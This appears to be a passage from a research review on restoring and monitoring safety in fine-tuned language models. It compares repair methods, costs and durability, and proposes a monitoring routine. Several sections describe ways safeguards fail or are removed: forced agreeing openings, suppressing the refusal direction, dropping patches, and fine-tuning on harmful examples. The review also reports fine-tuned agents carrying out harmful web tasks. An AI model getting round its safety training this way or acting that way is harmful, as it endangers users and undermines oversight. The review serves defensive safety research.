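| None | 18 / 10 / 11% | 3 / 5 / 2% | 12%, 40% | 1%, 59% |
| RESTA | 99 / 15 / 8% | 10 / 3 / 3% | 21%, 43% | 50%, 63% |
| EnchTable | 100 / 16 / 10% | 10 / 21 / 4% | 22%, 43% | 44%, 64% |
| Safe LoRA | 18 / 8 / 23% | 4 / 53 / 38% | 92%, 33% | 99%, 67% |
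| Safe Delta | 18 / 12 / 15% | 44 / 15 / 21% | 98%, 2% | 100%, 78% |
| One-shot repair | 100 / 67 / 13% | 36 / 53 / 2% | 33%, 40% | 40%, 58% |
| TRACE | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100%, 40% | 100%, 57% |

One-shot repair fully restored only the Llama model trained on 100 harmful examples. RESTA and EnchTable also repaired that model but did little for the other five in the first two columns, so its damage was probably easy to undo.

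Safe Delta's results show why an owner can't judge a repair by safety alone. The method made 98% of the mixed Llama model's replies safe but cut the model's accuracy in mathematics from 40% to 2%. On Qwen, it made every reply safe and raised accuracy from 59% to 78%, compared with 57% after TRACE. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had damaged Qwen's existing mathematical skills and that the repair recovered some of them. TRACE was the most reliable method in this test, but the paper's claim that TRACE consistently had the best balance of safety and usefulness is too strong.

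One-shot repair also had one serious side effect in Llama models trained only on database queries, where it cut accuracy from 81% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues had found no loss on the same task. Part of the difference may come from Li and colleagues' stricter measure, which compares the structure of the query rather than its words. In the other 11 combinations of model and task data, one-shot repair changed the task score by about a point at most. The collapse therefore looks like an exception, but an owner would need to test the model on its task to detect it.

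Choosing a strength is also harder for a provider that must use the same one for all its customers. Li and colleagues varied the strength of RESTA on two Llama models, one trained on harmful examples and the other on harmless summaries. As the strength increased, the first model's share of safe replies rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's summary score fell from 50.4 to 6.3. When they replaced RESTA's safety vector with the TRACE patch but added it the same way, they reached 97.8% safe replies with a summary score of 46.3. The quality of the correction evidently mattered more than the rule for adding it. The choice is easier for an owner with one model, because the strength has to suit only that model.

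### Why the two papers disagree about one-shot repair

The two groups' results conflict most clearly in their most similar experiments. Both groups trained Llama-3.1-8B on database queries with 500 harmful examples mixed in, and both repaired it with a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. Zhang and colleagues found that the repair cut the attack success rate from 96.4% to zero, while Li and colleagues found that it raised the share of safe replies from 20% to 35%.

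Neither the number of harmful examples nor the age of the model can explain this, because Zhang and colleagues again measured zero with 1,000 examples, and both groups used the same Llama model. Model age may have contributed to the failures with Qwen, since Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Li and colleagues used the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

A more likely cause is how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. Li and colleagues updated every weight for five passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Zhang and colleagues give settings for the repair but not for the fine-tuning that came before it, so their damage may have been shallower. The repair itself is small. With the usual optimisers, one update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so

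largest likely change ≈ number of updates × learning rate

A fixed number of small repair updates should work less well as the damage from fine-tuning grows. Ten repair updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ can move a weight by about 0.0002. Fine-tuning for five passes over 1,000 examples, in batches of eight, takes 625 updates, which at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ could move the weight by about 0.03, or about 150 times as far. Real updates partly cancel out, however, and a repair can restore refusal without reversing all the damage.

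Li and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned the Qwen model on 100 harmful examples for 30 passes instead of 5, the share of safe replies after one-shot repair fell from 36% to 23%. Guo and colleagues likewise needed fifty safety examples instead of ten after heavier fine-tuning.

The type of harmful data may matter too. In the re-test, the larger sets came from different collections, so any difference in results could be due to the number of examples, their type, or both.

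The tests also differed. Zhang and colleagues used the 330 requests from the 2023 study and the HarmBench classifier. Li and colleagues used StrongREJECT, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge for Llama. They also tried GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge. By its count, the unrepaired model trained on 100 harmful examples refused 23% of requests, the one trained on 500 refused 58%, and the one trained on 1,000 refused 43%. By that measure, the model trained on 100 examples, which one-shot repair fixed, had been the most damaged of the three. Li and colleagues report GPT-5.6-Luna's results only for unrepaired models and for TRACE, so the evidence that one-shot repair failed comes from a single judge for each model.

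Li and colleagues applied one-shot repair with one fixed example. An owner could add more examples if the first attempt failed, but Zhang and colleagues found that task scores began to drop noticeably as the number of safety examples grew.

One-shot repair probably fails after heavy training on harmful data, since it fell short in 11 of the 12 damaged models in the re-test. But Li and colleagues didn't measure safety after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, which is the case that matters most to an honest owner, so they neither confirm nor contradict the good results that Zhang and colleagues reported there.

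### Authors' own methods and independent tests

The results in both papers favour the researchers' own method. The same is true of Arazzi and colleagues' comparison for NeWTral, which translates unsafe adapters into safer ones. The untreated adapters had an ASR of 54.1%. Safe LoRA lowered it only to 53.7% and CSULoRA to 43.6%, while NeWTral lowered it to 10.5%. The comparison used adapters for a base model, which suits NeWTral much better than Safe LoRA.

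This need not involve dishonesty, because researchers know best how to tune their own method and tend to test it on the kind of damage they designed it to repair. But an owner should give more weight to a good result from a rival group than to one from the method's developers.

Independent comparisons would be better still, but so far they cover few repairs. Hossain and colleagues built SafeTuneBed to run many methods on the same data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven tasks, with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful examples mixed in, and the project took about 200 GPU-hours. They discuss results for ordinary LoRA and two prevention methods, Vaccine and Lisa. Their toolkit also includes Safe LoRA, but they give no figures for it when discussing the results.

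Even so, SafeTuneBed found that Lisa was the safest method with 30% harmful data but the least safe with harmless data. With the harmful data, Lisa's ASR on AdvBench was at most 49%, compared with 58% for Vaccine and over 62% for ordinary LoRA. With harmless data, Lisa's ASR was up to 39%, while ordinary LoRA and Vaccine stayed between 12% and 25%. An owner who chose a method for its resistance to harmful data could therefore make a model trained on harmless data less safe. The exact rates are uncertain because SafeTuneBed detects refusals only by set phrases.

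Other studies fill in parts of the picture:

- The Canadian study of safety and capability tested only one repair, Safe LoRA, with mixed results.
- *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares ways of training a damaged model to be safe again. Direct preference optimisation restored the most safety, except after LoRA damage, but made the models less useful.
- Han and Takahashi compared their own patch with RESTA and SafetyLock. Across the four axes of their audit, the patch recovered about 55% of the average loss in the small Llama models and about 36% in the small Qwen models.

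None of these studies compares full-parameter re-training, an ordinary safety adapter, one-shot repair and a reusable patch on the same damaged models. The two main comparisons leave out both full re-training and ordinary adapters, and neither measures over-refusal. The best evidence on re-training versus adapters still comes from Mou and colleagues, but they started from undamaged models.

### What a repair costs

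An owner can compare costs without waiting for a better benchmark:

total cost = preparation + number of models × (repair + evaluation) + running cost

Preparation happens once for each original model. The extra computing during use is the amount added to each reply multiplied by the number of replies. It is zero for any repair that the owner merges into the weights.

The example below uses a model with 8 billion parameters. Full-parameter re-training takes 0.8 GPU-hours per run, training a LoRA adapter takes 0.54, and one-shot repair takes 0.02. Preparing the TRACE patch took 1,245 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs, or 2.8 GPU-hours. Testing one version on five benchmarks takes 5.3 GPU-hours at the rate worked out earlier. The example leaves out tests of the unrepaired model because they are the same for every repair.

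The owner also has to decide how many versions to try. Suppose full re-training needs 15 versions to find a good mixture of data, and the adapter needs nine, with three checkpoints at each of three ranks. Compute is measured in GPU-hours.

| Repair | Preparation | Repair, per model | Evaluation, per model | Total for 1 model | Total for 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter re-training, 15 versions | 0 | 12 | 80 | 92 | 18,400 |
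| LoRA adapter, 9 versions from 3 runs | 0 | 1.6 | 48 | 50 | 9,900 |
| One-shot repair | 0 | 0.02 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 1,070 |
| Reusable patch | 2.8 | less than 0.001 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 1,070 |

The large differences come almost entirely from testing extra versions. If a provider searched for good settings on one model and reused them on the other 199, the total would fall to about 1,310 GPU-hours for full re-training and 1,220 for adapters. Full re-training would then take only about a fifth more GPU-hours than a reusable patch. But the reused settings may work poorly for some models, and the provider would still need a good supply of safety data.

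For one model, the patch costs more than one-shot repair, because nobody else shares the preparation. The number of models at which it becomes cheaper is

break-even number = difference in preparation / difference in repair time

In Li and colleagues' timings, the patch took 1,245 seconds to prepare and 0.41 seconds to apply to each model. One-shot repair took 15.0 seconds per model, so the patch takes less total time once there are about 86 models to repair. RESTA took 140 seconds to prepare and 6.7 seconds per model, which makes the patch faster overall from 176 models. EnchTable took 430 seconds per model, so the patch is faster overall from the third model.

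These savings are tiny compared with the GPU time that evaluation takes. Preparing the whole patch takes about half as much GPU time as testing one model. The main reasons for a provider to choose a patch are therefore that it works without customers' data and without separate settings for each model, and the seconds it saves matter little.

People's time can cost more than either. If someone spends two hours reading replies from each repaired model, 200 models take 400 hours. A provider could reduce this by reading fewer replies from models that pass every automatic test, but it would still have to run those tests on every model, because the same repair can work on one model and ruin another.

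### Choosing a repair

A model's owner can rule out many repair methods before any test, based on what they have. Seth and colleagues point out that editing weights requires the original model or another reference, while changing the fine-tuning process requires the task data. Steering doesn't suit an owner who needs to publish a repaired model file, because it doesn't produce one. A customer of a fine-tuning service can add training examples but can't edit the weights.

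Memory can also limit the choice of repair. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, repaired a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model without calculating gradients. At each step, they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, had a judge score each copy's replies, and moved the weights towards the alterations that scored best. An extra term pulled the weights back towards their starting values to protect other abilities.

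The method needs only 30 training prompts and no more GPU memory than running the model. It made the model safer and preserved most of its mathematical ability. However, the same judge guided the training and scored the final results, and Latif and colleagues don't show that the method takes less time or judging than ordinary reinforcement learning. It is worth trying mainly when the owner can run a model but not train it.

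The owner should set the largest acceptable loss in task performance before looking at the results, then choose the safest version within that limit that doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The task test has to be large enough to detect a loss of that size. For a model with 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 5.5 points on 200 questions and 2.2 points on 1,319, the size of a common school mathematics test. Even if both versions answer the same questions, a 200-question test is unlikely to detect a loss of one point.

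Training through an adapter doesn't always keep the loss of accuracy small. In Li and colleagues' tests of SafeReAct, training reasoning models on SafeChain through adapters lowered their accuracy by about 20%.

Some problems call for re-training from the start. If the owner finds harmful examples in the task data, it is usually cleanest to remove them and repeat the fine-tuning from the instruct model. If none of the available models follows the required safety policy, new examples are needed, although training an adapter on them may be enough. Full-parameter re-training is the last resort, for a model that no longer refuses harmful requests even when instructed to, or that can't be fixed by repairs that need less compute without losing too much task performance.

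Han and Takahashi describe the decision as whether to ship the model, withhold it or patch it. An owner who has only downloaded the model can also switch to a similar one. If that one passes the tests without a repair, switching may be cheaper than fixing the first.

The table lists a suggested starting point for each situation. The acceptable losses are rough guides based on the published results, and every repair still needs the tests for safety, over-refusal and task performance.

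| What the owner has | How the damage arose | Acceptable task loss | Try first | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original weights, no data | Harmless task data | 1–2 points | Average the two models | For full-parameter fine-tuning, remove the weak directions of the update |
| Fine-tuned weights and a few safety examples | Harmless task data | Under 1 point | One to ten safety examples | Up to fifty examples, then a LoRA adapter |
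| Fine-tuned weights and hundreds of safety examples | Harmless task data | 1–3 points | A LoRA adapter, with alarming but harmless requests in the data | Full-parameter re-training with general examples |
| Fine-tuned, original and base weights, and safety examples | Harmless task data, but the original was never very safe | 1–2 points | Merge with a safety-tuned copy | A LoRA adapter |
| API access only | Harmless task data | Under 1 point | At least ten safety examples through the fine-tuning service | Repeat the fine-tuning with safety examples mixed in |
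| Many customers' models from one original | Unknown, perhaps harmful | Under 2 points | A reusable patch trained against simulated damage | Repair or withhold the models that fail |
| A downloaded model and its original | Unknown | A few points | RESTA or a safety-direction patch, at several strengths | Use another model |
| Saved checkpoints or corrected examples | Bad advice or insecure code, with misbehaviour on other subjects | Up to 10% | An earlier checkpoint | Corrected examples from the same field |
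| Original weights and task data | Harmful examples in the task data | None beyond the removed examples | Remove them and repeat the fine-tuning | Add safety examples and repeat it again |
| Examples of a new safety policy | The original model never followed that policy | 1–3 points | Re-train through a LoRA adapter | Full-parameter re-training |
| Safe replies from another source | The model complies even when told to refuse | Several points | Full-parameter re-training with general examples | Start again from the instruct model |

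## Whether a repaired model stays safe

Most tests so far took place right after the repair. Later, the owner may fine-tune the model again, users may try to get around its refusals, and someone with a copy of the weights may remove the repair. The model may also receive kinds of harmful requests that the repair data didn't cover. Few studies test repaired models under these conditions. The evidence suggests that later fine-tuning can undo both a repair and full safety re-training.

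### Further fine-tuning

Many owners fine-tune a model again whenever they have new data or a new task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies how the resulting damage to safety builds up. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task, and tested the models on 240 harmful requests.

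On average, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral, and every order left both models less safe than they were at the start. The harm from a dataset also varied with its place in the order, so one that did little harm in one update may do more in the next. The science questions raised Llama's ASR to only 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last.

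The researchers also tried replay, which mixes the same 500 stored examples into every round of training. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were alarming but harmless requests with helpful answers. Replay adds two terms to the training loss:

loss = task loss + β × loss on the stored replies + α × squared difference from the original model's scores

The β term trains the model to give the stored replies, and the α term keeps the model's scores for each possible next token close to those of the original model. The table shows averages over three of the orders, with over-refusal measured on XSTest.

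| Training | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, ASR | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| With stored replies | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| With the original model's scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Matching the original model's scores worked well for Llama, which was fairly safe to begin with, but Mistral started out unsafe and stayed mostly unsafe. Training on the stored replies made both models safer than the originals, but they then refused a quarter of the harmless requests. On the harder OR-Bench test, Mistral trained with both terms refused 60.5% of harmless requests, up from 13.0%. Storing equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests cut this by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, but raised the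 ASR by 1 to 6 points. Task scores were similar throughout, so they would not have revealed the over-refusal.

These experiments started from intact instruct models. An owner who has repaired a model could use it as the one to match in later updates, but the study didn't test this.

### Repeated damage and repair

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* studies models whose safety was deliberately damaged and then repaired. The researchers used six training methods for both steps. Four were supervised: LoRA, two variants of it (QLoRA and AdaLoRA), and IA3, which rescales activations. The other two were DPO and ORPO, a related method that adds training to imitate the better answer in each pair. The researchers damaged the models by training them on 390 harmful questions with harmful answers, and repaired them with either 950 examples from the safe-rlhf dataset or 500 from hh-rlhf. They then tested the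 models on 1,900 harmful questions.

The researchers repaired Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For Llama, DPO was usually the most effective repair, but it reduced general ability, as other methods sometimes did. A LoRA repair with hh-rlhf lowered one Llama model's average score on four ability tests from 77.5 to 55.8, which the researchers attribute to the model's failure to follow instructions about answer format.

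Only ORPO did much damage to Gemma's safety, raising the share of questions the model answered unsafely from 2% to 80%. The other methods barely damaged it, and when the researchers tried to repair those versions, training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe.

The researchers also put Llama through five rounds of damage and repair with ORPO. The original model gave unsafe answers to 35% of the questions. The first repair with hh-rlhf lowered the rate only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds, neither the damage nor the repair changed it much, and it settled at about 77%. Repairs with safe-rlhf worked far better, but the rate after repair rose gradually over the rounds. General ability declined modestly over the five rounds.

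The researchers also reversed the damaging data, so that the model learned to prefer the safe answers to the same questions. This gave the best repairs, but they too became less effective each time. Because each round merged its adapter into the model, later repairs acted on weights that still contained the earlier changes. An owner can avoid this build-up by keeping the unrepaired versions and starting each repair from a clean copy. Ordinary updates with harmless data would probably degrade a model more slowly than these rounds did.

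### Whether full re-training lasts longer

If later fine-tuning also undoes full safety re-training, it would be unfair to reject a repair for the same weakness. Guo and colleagues provide the best comparison. The table shows the ASR of their instruct models after they trained all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly, with and without earlier extra safety training that had brought the ASR to 0%.

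| Extra safety training | Llama, Alpaca | Llama, Dolly | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 256 examples | 85.7% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

Training on the 256 examples gave no lasting protection, and those models ended up less safe than models with no extra training. Even training on 10,000 examples reduced the later damage by at most 16 points, and in one case it made the damage worse.

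The method of later fine-tuning mattered more, as it had without the extra safety training. With LoRA, the ASR of the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples rose only to 11.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 31.2% after 5,000. Selecting the harmless data helped less. With the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the ASR still exceeded 50% in every Llama model.

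No published study appears to have fine-tuned a repaired model and a fully re-trained one on the same new data, so nobody knows which would stay safe longer. A repair that needs little compute has a practical advantage, because the owner can apply it again after every update. Wang and colleagues designed SafeGene for models that receive repeated updates, and a TRACE patch takes less than a second to add.

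### Refusal that depends on the first few words

Some attacks make a model's answer begin with agreement, which usually leads the model to help with a harmful request, just as a fixed apology made fine-tuned models refuse more often. Researchers call this weakness shallow safety because safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares the word probabilities of a Llama base model and its safety-trained version at each position in the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was about 1.8 at the start and about 0.5 later on, so the safety-trained model writes much like the base model once an answer is under way.

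Bach and colleagues argue that later tokens receive a weaker training signal. Another, simpler reason may be that even a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little left to change in the later words.

Their remedy trains the neglected positions. At each position in a harmful answer, they find the 100 tokens that the base model favours most compared with the safety-trained model, and they penalise high scores for those tokens. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful terms. The model also learns to match a teacher:

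teacher's score = 1.2 × safety-trained model's score − 0.2 × base model's score

The teacher exaggerates whatever safety training changed. If the safety-trained model gives a token a score of 3 and the base model gives it 5, the teacher's score is 2.6. If the two models' scores are swapped, the teacher's score is 5.4.

In intact models, this training lowered the success rate of forced openings from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. It also kept the models safer after the same harmless LoRA fine-tuning. Llama then gave harmful answers to 12.3% of requests instead of 25.3%, and Qwen to 13.8% instead of 24.7%.

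The researchers then used the method to repair models they had already fine-tuned on Dolly. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 25.5% to 1.0%, slightly below the original model's 1.4%. Safe LoRA left the rate at 11.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 24.7% to 0.5%. Qwen's mathematics score also rose from 60.2% to 73.1%, but the repair data included problems from the same collection as the test, so the gain is weak evidence about other skills. Bach and colleagues report no over-refusal scores.

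Forced openings still succeeded 44.5% of the time after the repair, compared with 47.4% for the undamaged model and 73.4% after Safe LoRA. The repair restored the original model's safety, but also most of its vulnerability to forced openings. A repair that trains on one short refusal is unlikely to do better, because it teaches the model little beyond how to begin a response. Repaired models also remain at risk from other kinds of attack, as the automated attacks on the models repaired with SPECTRA showed.

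### When someone else holds the weights

Anyone who runs a model can leave out a separate safety patch, such as Han and Takahashi's or Li and colleagues' TRACE patch, unless the owner has merged it into the weights. Even then, a determined publisher can train against a known repair, as happened with NeWTral, or fine-tune the model on harmful answers. Han and Takahashi don't claim that their patch protects against attackers who adapt to it or hold the weights.

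Full re-training offers no better protection. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, 13 harmful examples, one per category, were enough to badly weaken the safety training Llama-3.1 had received from its developer.

Someone with the weights can also suppress the refusal direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that this removed 69% of the original Llama model's refusals, but only 6% after the model had trained on stored replies in every round. The result is encouraging, but they suppressed a single direction, calculated at one fixed layer, and tested on 60 harmful requests. After the training, refusal may depend on other directions.

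A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers avoids most of this. Its bigger risk is that someone accidentally installs a new version of the model without the patch. The provider would catch this mistake by testing the model with a few requests that only the unpatched version answers.

### Other languages

Most repair studies test their models only in English, which can miss the damage completely. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They sent it 291 harmful requests in each language. The share of Korean answers that a judge model flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while the English share did not detectably change. The Korean share rose by about as much when the training data contained no Korean.

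The judge overestimated the problem. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them, and each found a rise only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. The judge's flag rate for Korean answers to harmless requests was also 5.5 points higher for the fine-tuned model, so the judge was probably reacting partly to a change in style.

Nikkumbh and colleagues tried two ways to protect a model during fine-tuning. One was SafeGrad, which adjusts training steps that conflict with safety. The other added 47 of the original model's refusals to the training data, with five copies of each. In two runs, the Korean rate was 15.5% and 18.9% without protection, 8.2% and 9.6% with SafeGrad, and 6.2% both times with the added refusals. But adding refusals raised English over-refusal to about 15%, compared with 9.6% for the original model. The refused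 requests also came from the same collection as the test requests, which may have made this method look more effective than it is.

There is less evidence about repairing a finished model in other languages. RESTA, using a safety vector made from English questions, left much of the damage in Vietnamese unrepaired. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) finds that safety training also does not carry over reliably from English, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) finds the same for training only on languages with plentiful data. Training on several languages at once worked better in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). Safety gains in languages outside the training set were close to those in the trained languages, but the models lost some mathematical ability. The owner of a multilingual model should therefore include several languages in the repair data and test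 the model in every language its users will write in.

### Agents and long conversations

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless web tasks as an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, but the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 23.8% to 61.9%.

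Hahm and colleagues then tested a repair that does not change the weights. Starting every response with "I can't" made one fine-tuned agent refuse all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their method, PING, searches for a better opening. Another language model proposes 100 candidates over 20 rounds, and PING keeps the one with the best combined score for refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones. They report that PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3% for web agents and 44.6% for coding agents, with a 1.8% loss in task performance. Because the opening is separate from the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

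The nearest evidence for repairs that do change the weights comes from Han and Takahashi, whose benchmarks include 1,570 prompts from RedCode, a test of risky code execution. However, they report only an average over several kinds of cyberattack test, which is much weaker evidence than watching a repaired agent work through a whole task. *AgentBoundary* (2026) offers a suitable test. Its 2,787 families of tasks check whether an agent completes authorised work and stops before causing harm. No system tested so far has done both reliably.

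No one appears to have tested a repaired text model over long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three ordinary instruct models with two harmful goals. Nearly all first replies were safe, but the share of safe replies fell as low as 15% as the conversations continued. A repair that only restores the original model's behaviour would probably not fix this weakness.

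### A monitoring routine

Seth and colleagues recommend measuring the damage, repairing it, and rerunning the same tests before release. The owner should repeat this after every change to the weights, the adapters or the model's standing instructions. Checking how far the refusal direction has moved can't replace these tests. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the Mistral model that best preserved its original direction had an attack success rate of 46.7%, while one whose direction had moved much further had a rate of 1.0%.

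The owner should test each new version on the same prompts as the last version they accepted after full testing, and compare the results. Comparing it only with the previous update can hide a slow decline in safety, since five updates that each add 2 points to the ASR add 10 points in total.

There is no established threshold for when a model needs a new repair, but the rise in ASR should at least exceed the margin of error. If an update makes 14 of 330 replies newly unsafe and 4 newly safe, the ASR rises by 3.0 percentage points, with a margin of about 2.5, so the rise is probably real. A single reply that gives serious, usable help with a grave harm should also delay the release, whatever the average ASR.

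| Test after each update | Result that calls for action | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, both general and from the model's own field | The ASR rises by more than the margin of error | Apply the repair again to a clean copy of the new version |
| Alarming but harmless requests | Over-refusal exceeds the owner's limit | Weaken the repair or add harmless examples |
| The owner's task and general ability | The loss exceeds the limit set in advance | Try a weaker repair or a different one |
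| Harmful and harmless requests in every language served | Flagged answers rise in any language | Ask a native speaker to read a sample, then add examples in that language |
| Long conversations, and tool use in a closed test environment | The model helps with a harmful goal or takes a harmful action that the accepted version refused | Hold the release and add examples of that situation |
| Requests that only the unpatched model answers | The model answers any of them | Check that the patch is in place |

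If two different repairs fail, or each repair reduces the model's abilities more than the last, the owner should stop adding repairs, return to the original instruct model, and repeat the fine-tuning with the accumulated safety examples mixed in. If that fails too, full safety re-training is worth its cost, but the re-trained model will need the same tests after its next update.
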